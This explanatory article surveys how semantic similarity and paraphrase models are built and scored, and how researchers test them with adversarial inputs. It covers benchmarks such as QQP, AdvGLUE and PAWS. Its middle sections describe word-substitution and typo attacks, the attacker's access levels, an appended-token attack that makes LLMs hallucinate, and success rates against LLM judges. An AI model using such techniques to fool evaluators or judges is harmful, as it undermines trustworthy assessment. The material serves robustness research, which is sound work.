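# Testing Semantic Similarity and Paraphrase Models on Adversarial Inputs

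## How similarity and paraphrase models work and how they are usually scored

Semantic similarity and paraphrase models judge whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, or how close their meanings are. A question-and-answer site can use one to detect when a new question repeats an earlier one in different words. Search engines use them to find documents that match a query in meaning and not only in wording, and developers use them to reuse stored answers and to score machine-written summaries. Researchers mostly test these models on clean benchmarks, which are sets of ordinary examples that were not chosen to make a model fail. Adversarial inputs are a harder test because they are built or selected to make a model err, while the correct answer stays clear to people.

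### Same, similar, related

Take three sentences:

- The council approved the new bridge.
- The new bridge won the council's approval.
- The council rejected the new bridge.

Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding, yes or no, whether two texts have the same meaning. The two approval sentences are paraphrases of each other, and the rejection sentence does not paraphrase either one.

Semantic textual similarity (STS) instead scores how close two sentences are in meaning, usually from 0 to 5. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), the report on a yearly competition in the task, gives the scale that guides human annotators. A 5 means the sentences are completely equivalent, a 4 means only unimportant details differ, and a 3 means important information differs or is missing. A 2 means the sentences share only some details, a 1 means they share only a topic, and a 0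 means they have nothing in common. The approval sentences would get a 5. "Approved" against "rejected" would perhaps get a 2, judging from a sample pair for annotators that scores 2, in which birds fly out of a nest in one sentence and into it in the other.

Semantic relatedness is looser still. It measures how strongly two texts are connected in any way, so texts that contradict each other can still score high. Cer and colleagues give the example of "night" and "day", which are highly related but not particularly similar. The sentences about approving and rejecting the bridge are about as related as two sentences can be, so a system that uses relatedness to test for sameness will treat them as interchangeable.

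Sameness of meaning has no single agreed definition. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) reviews several. Under a strict definition, two texts are equivalent when a reader can infer each from the other. Looser definitions accept approximate equivalence, and Zhou and colleagues start from one of these.

### Embedding models, cross-encoders and prompted language models

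An embedding model processes each text on its own and turns it into a list of numbers, the embedding. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, lays out the steps. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a transformer, a neural network that computes a vector for every token in light of the tokens around it. It then pools those vectors into one, often by averaging them. To compare two texts, a program takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v:

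cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Two embeddings that point the same way get the maximum of 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

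A model has to be trained to give sentences with similar meanings embeddings that point in similar directions. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) showed how much this training helps in *Sentence-BERT*. They first averaged the raw outputs of BERT, a leading language model of the time. The resulting embeddings agreed with human similarity ratings at 54.8 on a 100-point correlation scale, averaged over seven datasets, which was worse than the 61.3 from averaging much simpler word vectors. They then trained the same network further on sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and agreement rose to 74.9.

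Another of their training recipes shows the principle more directly. It takes an anchor sentence a, a sentence p that should lie close to it and a sentence n that should not, and adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + ε, 0)

where the letters now stand for the sentences' embeddings. The quantity reaches zero once p is closer to a than n is, by at least the margin ε. What "should lie close" means is up to whoever picks the examples. This is why, as Baidya points out, a model that has learned to group paraphrases will not necessarily place a question near its answer.

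A cross-encoder takes both texts as a single input and outputs a score for the pair, so each word of one text can affect how the network processes each word of the other. An embedding model compresses each text before comparing them. Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on arguments from online debates about topics absent from the training data. The larger cross-encoder reached a correlation of 60.3, and the matching embedding model reached 53.1. On the STS Benchmark, a more ordinary test, their best cross-encoder led by less than three points.

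A cross-encoder is slow on large collections because it has to run once for every pair. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences means scoring just under 50 million pairs. Reimers and Gurevych reported that this takes about 65 hours on a single graphics processor. Their embedding model needed about 5 seconds to embed the sentences and a hundredth of a second to compare the embeddings. Many search systems therefore combine the designs by having an embedding model pick a shortlist and a cross-encoder rescore it, a step called reranking.

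A prompted large language model (LLM) receives the texts with a plain-language instruction and needs no task-specific training. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared ten LLMs with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks, prompting the LLMs for either a similarity rating on the dataset's own scale or a yes or no. The best LLM, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost $154 for one pass through the tasks, while an embedding model of nearly the same overall quality cost 11 cents. Generating reasoning text before the answer accounted for 28% to 81% of the reasoning models' cost. On the same hardware, the embedding models processed 2.5 to 736 times as many tokens per second as the LLMs. El Assadi and colleagues conclude that embedding models should remain the default for similarity work, with LLMs kept for searches that require real reasoning.

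To turn any similarity score into a yes-or-no decision, a system needs a threshold, the score above which it treats two texts as equivalent. With a threshold of 0.85, a pair scoring 0.87 counts as the same and a pair scoring 0.82 as different. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces false positives (different meanings called the same) but adds false negatives (the same meaning called different). No single threshold suits every model, because one model may spread its scores widely while another scores nearly every pair above 0.7. A prompted LLM that outputs only "yes" or "no" also has a cut-off, but the developer has no number to adjust.

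The choice of threshold also affects published results. El Assadi and colleagues follow a convention of trying thresholds on the test set itself and keeping the best one for each embedding model. A company that deploys such a model has to set the threshold before it sees the real inputs, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

### The standard clean benchmarks

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) consists of sentence pairs from online news, where several outlets report the same event. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, began with 13 million candidate pairs. They kept pairs that shared at least three words without being trivial edits of each other, then ran a classifier that they had deliberately skewed to accept near misses as well as paraphrases. They drew 5,801 pairs at random from its output. Two people judged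 each pair and a third settled disagreements; 67% of the pairs were judged equivalent. The two judges agreed 84% of the time, which surprised Dolan and Brockett because they had deliberately left the task vague. Requiring strict two-way inference would have left them with sentences that were worded almost identically, so they allowed pairs in which one sentence contained a detail that the other lacked.

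Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, each labelled as duplicate or not. The Center for Data Innovation illustrates the task with "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer version that opens "If I had to choose between learning Java and Python". QQP has 404,290 labelled pairs, according to TensorFlow's *quora* listing, which makes it about seventy times the size of MRPC. About 37% of its pairs are duplicates, whereas most MRPC pairs are paraphrases.

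For the STS Benchmark, Cer and colleagues selected 8,628 English sentence pairs from the 2012 to 2017 STS competitions. A breakdown on the competition's mailing list, STS SemEval, gives 4,299 pairs from news, 3,250 from captions and 1,079 from forums. The labels are graded scores, so the pairs do not divide into positives and negatives. In the 2017 round, each score was the average of five crowd workers' ratings.

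*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined these three datasets with six other language tasks into one benchmark. The split sizes below are for the GLUE versions of the datasets, and the more precise counts come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023).

| Benchmark | Training pairs | Development pairs | Test pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | yes/no, 67% yes |
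| QQP | about 364,000 | about 40,000 | about 391,000 | yes/no, 37% yes in training |
| STS Benchmark | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | 0 to 5 |

QQP's test labels are private, and Wang and colleagues note that their balance differs from that of the training set.

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a collection of datasets with fixed scoring rules and a public leaderboard. *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Kumar, Upadhye and Piedy, 2026) lists it as having 56 datasets, eight types of task and 112 languages, and it has grown since its first release. The task types that matter most here are STS, pair classification (which includes paraphrase and duplicate detection) and retrieval, which means finding the right documents for a query.

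### The usual metrics

Accuracy is the share of pairs that a model labels correctly. Suppose four of ten pairs are paraphrases, and a model labels five pairs as paraphrases, three of them correctly. The model has labeled three paraphrases and four non-paraphrases correctly, so its accuracy is 70%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's "yes" labels that are correct (here 3/5), and recall, the share of true paraphrases that it finds (3/4). In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67. Wang and colleagues report it beside accuracy for MRPC and QQP because the labels are unbalanced. Both scores need a baseline, as a program that ignores the text shows. It gets 67% accuracy and an F1 of 0.80 if it labels every MRPC pair a paraphrase, and 63% accuracy and an F1 of zero if it labels every QQP training pair "not a duplicate".

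The area under the precision-recall curve lets an evaluator compare models without choosing a single threshold. The evaluator ranks the pairs by score, lowers the threshold one pair at a time, and plots precision against recall at each step. Evaluators usually approximate the area with average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each true paraphrase. If the true paraphrases rank first and third among four pairs, precision is 1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third, so average precision is 0.83.

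Spearman correlation, the standard metric for STS, measures how well the model's ranking of the pairs matches the human ranking. For example, if people rate three pairs 5, 3 and 1, and a model gives them cosines of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.85, the order is the same, so the correlation is a perfect 1. If the model swapped the top two pairs, the correlation would be 0.5. A model with a perfect correlation can still make useless decisions, because at a threshold of 0.8 this one would call all three pairs equivalent. The 2017 competition used Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation between the two sets of scores is to a straight line. Reimers and Gurevych argue that Pearson suits STS badly, and MTEB uses Spearman.

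Search evaluations use NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). In the simplest case, a relevant document at rank i contributes 1/log₂(i + 1), and the evaluator divides the total by the best total possible. If a query has one relevant document, a system scores 1 for putting it first, 0.5 for putting it third and 0 for leaving it out of the top ten. Papers commonly multiply this metric and Spearman correlation by 100.

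### What current models score

In a 2026 comparison by El Assadi and colleagues, the best embedding model on the STS Benchmark, Jina-v5-S, reached a Spearman correlation of 94.9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 92.6. The best system in Reimers and Gurevych's 2019 tests reached 88.8, but the results are not strictly comparable because El Assadi and colleagues scored a fixed sample of 500 pairs. Averaged across ten STS datasets, the best embedding model and the best LLM did about equally well, at 88.8 and 88.5. The comparison covered ten LLMs, none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Scores varied widely between datasets, and no model scored above 73.6 on a multilingual set of news articles.

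Near the top of the scale, some of the remaining error may come from the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 4.5 to a pair in which one sentence used "Islamist" and the other "Islamic". The annotators gave the pair a 5, so the model's lower score counts as an error even though the distinction is defensible.

The datasets in the comparison most similar to QQP and MRPC are a set of duplicate technical questions and a set of paraphrases from Twitter. Several embedding models scored 99.8 out of 100 on the duplicates, and the best scored 90.2 on the Twitter pairs. The top LLM scores were 86.6 on the duplicates and 87.6 on the Twitter pairs. The comparison favors the embedding models because their thresholds were picked on the test data, while the LLMs had to answer yes or no.

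Retrieval scores are much further from their ceiling. On five tasks from BEIR, a standard collection of search datasets, the embedding model Qwen3-E-8B had an average NDCG@10 of 63.1, against 39.8 for BM25, a classic keyword-matching formula. Reranking the embedding model's results with a slower model lowered the average to 60.3 at best. On BRIGHT, a collection of queries that require reasoning to match to the right document, the same embedding model scored only 22.3, and an LLM reranker raised that to 35.1.

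## When an altered input is a fair test

When a tester changes a word in a sentence and a paraphrase model changes its answer, the model has made a mistake only if the new answer is wrong. Published attacks on language models have often counted a changed answer as an error even though the edit had altered the meaning. The problem is worse for models that judge whether sentences mean the same thing, because checking that a test input is valid requires the same judgment.

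### Two directions of change

Testers usually start from an ordinary pair of texts (a, b) whose correct label they know, such as a = "The council approved the new bridge" and b = "The new bridge won the council's approval". They then edit one text to get a new pair (a′, b). The new pair is adversarial if the tester built or selected it to make the model err and if the correct label is still clear to people.

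Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether "The council approved the new bridge" is a paraphrase of a second text. Changing the first text to "The council okayed the new bridge" preserves its meaning, so the model should still answer "yes". Changing it to "The council nearly approved the new bridge" alters the meaning, so the model should switch to "no", even though only one word is new.

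*From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which describes an attack on LLM text classifiers, uses the common definition that an altered sentence is adversarial if it keeps the original meaning but the LLM misclassifies it. A test of a paraphrase model also needs edits that change the meaning. If every edit preserved the meaning, a program that always answers "same" would pass, and if every edit changed it, so would a program that answers "different" whenever two texts are not identical.

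An edit that preserves the meaning of one text in a pair leaves the correct label unchanged, whatever the other text is, but an edit that changes the meaning may or may not change the label. For example, "The council approved the new bridge" and "The council approved the new library" are not paraphrases, and they still aren't after "nearly" is inserted into one of them. Meaning-changing edits are therefore most informative when the tester starts with a pair of true paraphrases or compares the edited text with its own original.

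Graded similarity is harder to test because nobody can work out from an edit exactly how much the score should fall. But a tester can check whether the model rates a version that kept the meaning as more similar to the original than a version that lost it.

### Noise, unfamiliar text and attacker knowledge

If a tester deletes random letters from a thousand questions, the model's accuracy on them estimates how well it handles sloppy typing on average. TextBugger, an attack from 2019, also makes typos, but it first identifies the words that matter most to the model's answer and misspells those. An individual typo may look the same in both tests, but the attack's failure rate does not estimate what ordinary users would experience.

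In a domain shift, the test texts come from a different source or cover a different subject than the training data, and nobody has picked them for their difficulty. Reimers and Gurevych tested this kind of shift using debate topics absent from the training data.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded users' questions to make LLMs give answers that a supplied document did not support. They distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker can read the model's internals, including gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. A gray-box attacker gets the numerical scores behind the model's choice of words, and a black-box attacker gets only the final output.

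For similarity models, the boundary between gray-box and black-box is blurry because the output is often a score. An attacker who sees the cosine similarity drop from 0.88 to 0.86 knows that the last edit helped, while one who sees only "duplicate" or "not duplicate" gets much less information. *LBA* (2026) describes an attack for this harder, label-only case when the attacker can make only a few queries.

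A transferred attack uses inputs built against a different model, called a surrogate. Any fixed adversarial benchmark is a transferred attack on the models that come after it. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs inputs around a specific defense. If a developer puts a spell-checker in front of a duplicate detector, old typo attacks will mostly stop working, which makes the defense look strong. But an adaptive tester would switch to typos that are real words, such as "form" for "from". Failing on valid transferred inputs is good evidence of a weakness, while passing them is much weaker evidence of robustness.

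### Four constraints on altered text

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sorted the requirements for a valid altered text into four constraints, which they illustrated with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Semantics: the text keeps its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates this.
- Grammaticality: the edit adds no grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
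- Overlap: the new text stays close to the old one character by character, so heavy misspelling is out.
- Non-suspicion: a reader would not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

Not every test needs all four constraints. For example, an attack that paraphrases whole sentences has to drop the overlap constraint. When a tester changes a sentence's meaning to test a similarity model, they violate the semantics constraint on purpose and can keep the other three.

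Morris and colleagues then examined two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier errs. The classifiers labeled film and business reviews as positive or negative. For each combination of attack and dataset, the researchers drew 100 successful examples and had ten crowd workers rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the original meaning. They required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the attack counted as a success because the classifier switched from positive to negative.

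Morris and colleagues warn that people asked whether two sentences are "similar" tend to say yes when the sentences share most of their words, even if they mean different things. Earlier studies had often asked about similarity, which probably made the attacks seem better at preserving meaning than they were.

The researchers next tightened TextFooler's automatic checks. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between the embeddings of the old and new sentences. They chose both thresholds from human ratings. They then added LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. Average ratings for preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and the attack success rate (the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns into errors) fell from over 80% to under 20%.

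| Dataset | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | film review sentiment | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | business review sentiment | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | film review sentiment | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | does one sentence follow from another? | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | does one sentence follow from another? | 95.1% | 14.8% |

None of this is paraphrase data. SNLI and MNLI do consist of sentence pairs, but the human ratings covered only the sentiment reviews.

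A cosine of 0.98 allows very little editing, so the stricter attack probably loses some good rewordings along with the bad ones, and the drop doesn't show that most of the original successes were invalid. It does show that a success rate means little without the constraints behind it. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because its checks were looser. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's did better on Rotten Tomatoes, with 95.0% against 91.1%.

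A larger human study found big differences between attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Participants gave the original sentiment label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on altered texts. Texts altered by two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, kept their label 55.4% of the time, barely above chance. TextFooler's examples kept theirs 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from unaltered text.

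Yet the same participants gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. This change in meaning matters little for a sentiment classifier, because a review can lose half its content and still be positive. But a paraphrase model's correct answer depends on the content itself, so an attack that looks valid on reviews may well be invalid on sentence pairs.

### AdvGLUE and its 422 question pairs

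*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGLUE, the most thorough attempt to build a validated adversarial test that includes paraphrase identification. AdvGLUE adapts five tasks from the GLUE benchmark, including Quora duplicate questions (QQP), using 14 attack methods.

Five methods change words. TextBugger makes typos, TextFooler picks words with similar embeddings, BERT-ATTACK uses BERT to find words that fit the context, SememePSO uses a knowledge base of word meanings, and CompAttack combines these strategies in a white-box attack. Five more work on whole sentences. Three of these rewrite the sentence, and two append distractions such as a random web address. Wang and colleagues did not use the distractions on QQP, because appended material might change whether two questions are equivalent. The last four methods are collections of examples that people wrote or generated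 from templates.

For QQP, the automatic attacks started from 1,000 pairs in the development set. The resulting examples then had to pass several filters:

1. Each attack targeted one of three surrogates: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, or an ensemble of RoBERTa models. An altered pair survived only if it also fooled the other two.
2. Word-level examples dropped out if more than 15% of the words had changed. For rewritten sentences, the researchers kept those closest to the original according to BERTScore, a metric that compares texts token by token using BERT's vectors.
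3. Five crowd workers labeled each remaining pair. It survived if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original one.

The workers first had to pass a training round by getting at least 85% of their answers correct. Of 100 candidates for QQP, 58 qualified. Wang and colleagues did not apply these filters to the template and human-written examples, which they considered valid by construction.

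On QQP, the average attack success rate was 42.28% before this curation and 1.99% after it. TextBugger's rate remained the highest, at 5.87%, while BERT-ATTACK's fell from 43.66% to 0.76%. The final test set has 422 pairs: 320 from word-level attacks, 37 from sentence rewriting and 65 from templates. The templates provide the clearest changes in meaning, such as between being an analyst and becoming one. TextBugger supplies 151 pairs, so more than a third of the test is about spelling.

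Wang and colleagues trained ten models on the ordinary QQP data and tested them on both versions. The last four in the table use training methods meant to improve robustness.

| Model | Ordinary QQP accuracy | AdvGLUE QQP accuracy | AdvGLUE QQP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7 | 37.9 | 16.6 |
| RoBERTa | 92.0 | 57.1 | 41.8 |
| ELECTRA | 92.6 | 61.4 | 42.4 |
| T5 | 90.8 | 63.0 | 55.7 |
| ALBERT | 92.3 | 56.4 | 32.4 |
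| DeBERTa | 92.3 | 60.4 | 48.0 |
| SMART (BERT) | 90.3 | 36.5 | 20.2 |
| SMART (RoBERTa) | 91.2 | 64.2 | 44.3 |
| FreeLB (RoBERTa) | 92.6 | 42.2 | 31.1 |
| InfoBERT (RoBERTa) | 92.3 | 49.3 | 35.5 |

Of the 422 pairs, 297 are not duplicates. A program that always answers "not a duplicate" would therefore get 70.4% accuracy, which beats every model in the table. A program that always answers "duplicate" would get an F1 of 45.7, which beats all but T5 and DeBERTa.

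These comparisons make the models look worse than they are because of how the test pairs were selected. Most are pairs that earlier training runs of BERT and RoBERTa got wrong, and the table reports new runs of the same kinds of model. BERT's accuracy of 37.9% therefore does not mean that it errs on 62% of altered questions in general. The results for ELECTRA, T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa are more informative because these models were not used to select the pairs. Each still lost at least 27 points. With 422 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so the ranking near the top is not reliable. All ten models date from 2021 or earlier.

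#### What the 90% figure counts

Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that around 90% of the examples from most attacks either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators too. Their filtering data do not support this, because around 60% to 80% of all examples were removed for low transfer between surrogates or excessive word changes before anyone looked at them.

For word-level attacks on QQP, the breakdown of all successful examples is as follows:

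| Outcome | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Did not fool the other surrogates | 50.7% |
| Changed too many words | 34.0% |
| Annotators did not reach four votes | 5.7% |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 4.7% |
| Survived | 5.0% |

An example that BERT misclassifies but RoBERTa gets right may still be valid and expose a weakness that RoBERTa lacks. Changing more than 15% of the words also doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, particularly in a short question, where changing two words can exceed that limit.

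Annotators saw only about 15% of the examples. Of those, 37% failed to get four matching votes, 31% got a different label and 32% kept their original label. So roughly two thirds of the judged examples were ambiguous or mislabeled. That is a serious problem, but the rate is below 90% and may not hold for the examples that weren't judged. The transfer filter could even have made the sample worse. If an edit truly turns a duplicate into a non-duplicate, good models will all change their answer, and the filter will count this as fooling all three.

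Not every example that survived is clearly valid, either. In one published QQP example, an attack changed "influenced" to "infected", so the question asks which strangers have infected your life the most. The official label still treats it as equivalent to a question about influence. Most readers would guess what the writer meant, but "not equivalent" is also a defensible answer. Another example appears to be mislabeled. One question in the original pair asked about learning martial arts at 26 and the other at 24, and the pair was correctly labeled "not equivalent". The rewriting attack changed the 26 to 24, which makes the questions equivalent, yet the benchmark counts "equivalent" as an error.

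### When one similarity model checks another

Most attacks on text models check their own edits with an embedding model. If the cosine similarity between the old and new text is above a threshold, the attack treats the meaning as preserved. Morris points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) that the embedding model can be wrong too, so when an attack reports a success, the error may be in either the embedding model or the model under attack.

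One example comes from a test of whether one sentence follows from another. An edit turned "Two men are sitting down" into "Two women are standing down", and the model under attack correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. But the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model often used to check whether an edit preserves meaning, gave the two versions a cosine similarity of 0.93. A standard attack would therefore treat the edit as preserving meaning and count the model's correct answer as an error.

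When the model under attack is itself a similarity model, the check becomes circular. In the extreme case, the tester uses the same embedding model for both roles. Suppose the tester accepts only edits with a cosine of at least 0.98 between a and a′, which corresponds to an angle of at most 11.5 degrees. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so for any other text b,

angle(a′, b) ≤ angle(a, b) + 11.5°

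If the system's threshold for "equivalent" is a cosine of 0.85, or 31.8 degrees, then no accepted edit can make the model reject a pair that it scored above about 0.94, or 20.3 degrees. The model passes on these pairs because the tester has discarded every edit that would have moved the text far enough to cross the threshold.

Using a different embedding model as the checker removes this guarantee, but both models may miss the same changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, replaced words in news articles with synonyms, antonyms or random words and measured the cosine similarity between the altered and original texts. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. The average cosine stayed roughly above 0.8 even with up to ten words replaced by random common ones, while attacks often set their thresholds around 0.85 or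 lower. Other sentence encoders gave similar results.

Such a check matters because many proposed replacements are poor. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary-like database WordNet. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence. Another 75.4% matched a different sense of the word, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". These figures are approximate because an automatic tool identified the word senses.

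Chiang and Lee also found that the stricter version of TextFooler often produced wrong verb forms, which keep cosine similarity high and which LanguageTool tends to miss. When they deliberately corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per text, LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors. Morris and colleagues had reported that their stricter attack introduced no grammatical errors, but they had used LanguageTool both to filter the examples and to count the errors.

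A similarity check is no help with meaning-changing edits, because the most interesting inputs are those where embedding models miss the change in meaning. To attack the checking models directly, Morris instead used a rule that replaced at least three words with antonyms, then looked for cases where the similarity score stayed high. These attacks succeeded less than half as often as ordinary attacks on classifiers. He takes this to suggest that most published adversarial examples may be genuine errors by the attacked model, but comparing the success rates of two different attacks does not show what share of either attack's examples is valid.

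His tests on ordinary data give another reason for caution. On QQP, the Universal Sentence Encoder ranked a random duplicate above a random non-duplicate 82.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On PAWS, a dataset in which even the non-paraphrases share most of their words, it did so only 60.8% of the time. The encoder is therefore weakest on the pairs it has to check, because word-replacement attacks produce pairs that look much more like those in PAWS than those in QQP.

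### People and LLMs as judges

Human judges avoid the circularity, but they are not a perfect standard. AdvGLUE's qualified workers matched the official label on 86.4% of ordinary QQP pairs individually and on 90% by majority vote, so some of the adversarial pairs that failed the final vote would have failed it without any edit. People are also too slow and expensive to check every candidate during an automatic search, which may go through thousands.

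Recent work increasingly uses LLMs to judge altered inputs. *LBA* used GPT-4o to assess the outputs of five attacks on film reviews. The best scores were 66.2% for keeping the original meaning and 38.0% for natural fluency. Many outputs of 2026 attacks therefore still look doubtful as fair tests.

Sharma and colleagues built the stricter definition of a paraphrase into their test. An LLM judge had to find that the original and reworded questions each followed from the other. For some attacks, running the judge at every step would have taken too much computation, so they filtered by cosine similarity during the search and applied the judge to the final result. A failure counted toward the attack success rate only if the judge accepted the rewording. Their other main measure, accuracy under attack, is less fair to the model because its formula counts a rejected rewording as a wrong answer.

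They also made an exception for one attack, which appends up to three tokens to the question. They assumed that such a suffix adds no meaning. This attack had the highest success rate against most of the open models.

To check the judge, two people labeled 150 random examples. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.680 and 0.639 on whether the meaning was the same, and 0.799 and 0.860 on whether the answer was faithful to the document. Sameness of meaning was harder to judge, even though the judge had detailed instructions.

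An LLM that decides whether two questions mean the same thing is also a paraphrase identification model, so using one as a judge reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. An LLM judge is more useful for testing a small embedding model than for testing another LLM, which may make the same mistakes. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also reports attack success rates of 44.9% against LLM judges of code translation and 35.3% against judges of machine translation, with large differences between judge models. Those attacks were deliberate, but a search that generates candidates until an LLM accepts one can exploit the judge's errors unintentionally. The most practical way to measure this is to have people label a random sample of the accepted examples and to report how often they disagree with the judge.

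## Pairs that share words but differ in meaning

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain exactly the same words but describe trips in opposite directions. A paraphrase model that labels them equivalent produces a false positive. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset designed to provoke this error. The dataset, Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, has 108,463 sentence pairs from Quora and Wikipedia with very high lexical overlap.

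QQP contains few pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. Of its roughly 400,000 pairs, only about 1,000 consist of the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model trained on QQP can therefore treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning, and the ordinary QQP test will seldom penalize it.

### Building PAWS

First, a program labels each word in a source sentence with its part of speech. It also labels names as people, locations or organizations when its confidence is at least 95%. "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes the template "noun, preposition, location, preposition, location".

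The program then refills the template from left to right with the sentence's own words. It uses each word or name once, and only in a slot with the matching tag. A long sentence has too many possible orders to try, so the program uses beam search, which keeps only the 100 most promising partial sentences at each slot. A language model trained on a billion words scores how natural each one is. The program takes the best complete sentence that differs from the original and accepts it if its log-likelihood is at most 3.0 below the original's. Only about 3% of candidates passed this stage. Hand-written rules also removed nearly all the pairs that only changed "A and B" to "B and A".

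Swapping words does not always change the meaning. Swapping the two places in "flights from New York to Florida" reverses the trip, but swapping the prepositions as well gives "flights to Florida from New York", which means the same as the original. People therefore had to label the pairs.

Annotators first read each generated sentence without seeing its source. Of the 16,280 made from Quora questions, they accepted 10,699, corrected 3,626 and rejected 1,955. Five people then judged whether each accepted or corrected sentence meant the same as its source, and Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. They dropped one pair because three raters said the meanings differed and two said they didn't. It consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Even before this filtering,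 individual raters matched the majority 92.0% of the time on Quora pairs and 94.7% on Wikipedia pairs.

The swaps changed the meaning in 67% of cases from Quora and 88% of those from Wikipedia. To get more true paraphrases with high word overlap, Zhang and colleagues used back-translation. They translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, keeping the five best translations in each direction, so a sentence could yield up to 25 rewordings. They kept rewordings whose word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's, and made sure at least half changed the word order. Five people rated each pair, and 94.9% of the pairs were paraphrases.

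The last step balanced the labels by combining the two methods. Suppose a Wikipedia sentence s has a swapped version w and a back-translated version b. If people judged both w and b to be paraphrases of s, then w and b count as paraphrases of each other. If only one kept the meaning of s, they count as non-paraphrases. If neither did, the pair is left out, because two sentences that both differ in meaning from s may or may not have the same meaning. Without these combinations, a model could have scored well by recognizing which method produced a pair.

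The finished Wikipedia part has 65,401 pairs, of which 44.2% are paraphrases, plus about 30,000 extra swapped pairs for training. The Quora part has 12,665 pairs, of which only 31.3% are paraphrases. It contains no back-translations because the translation systems handled Quora questions poorly.

AdvGLUE selected examples that had fooled a particular model, and this selection makes BERT look especially bad. PAWS did not select its pairs this way, so its results don't have this effect.

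### Reading the 33.5%

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP and tested them on 677 held-out pairs from the Quora part of PAWS. They then retrained the models on QQP plus about 12,000 PAWS pairs. In the table, "area" is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Model | QQP accuracy | PAWS accuracy (area), trained on QQP | PAWS accuracy (area), trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
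| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 (27.1) | 30.0 (27.3) |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 (37.9) | 57.6 (52.3) |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 (26.9) | 66.5 (48.1) |
| DecAtt | 87.8 | 33.3 (26.3) | 67.4 (51.1) |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 (32.4) | 83.8 (77.8) |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 (35.1) | 85.0 (83.1) |

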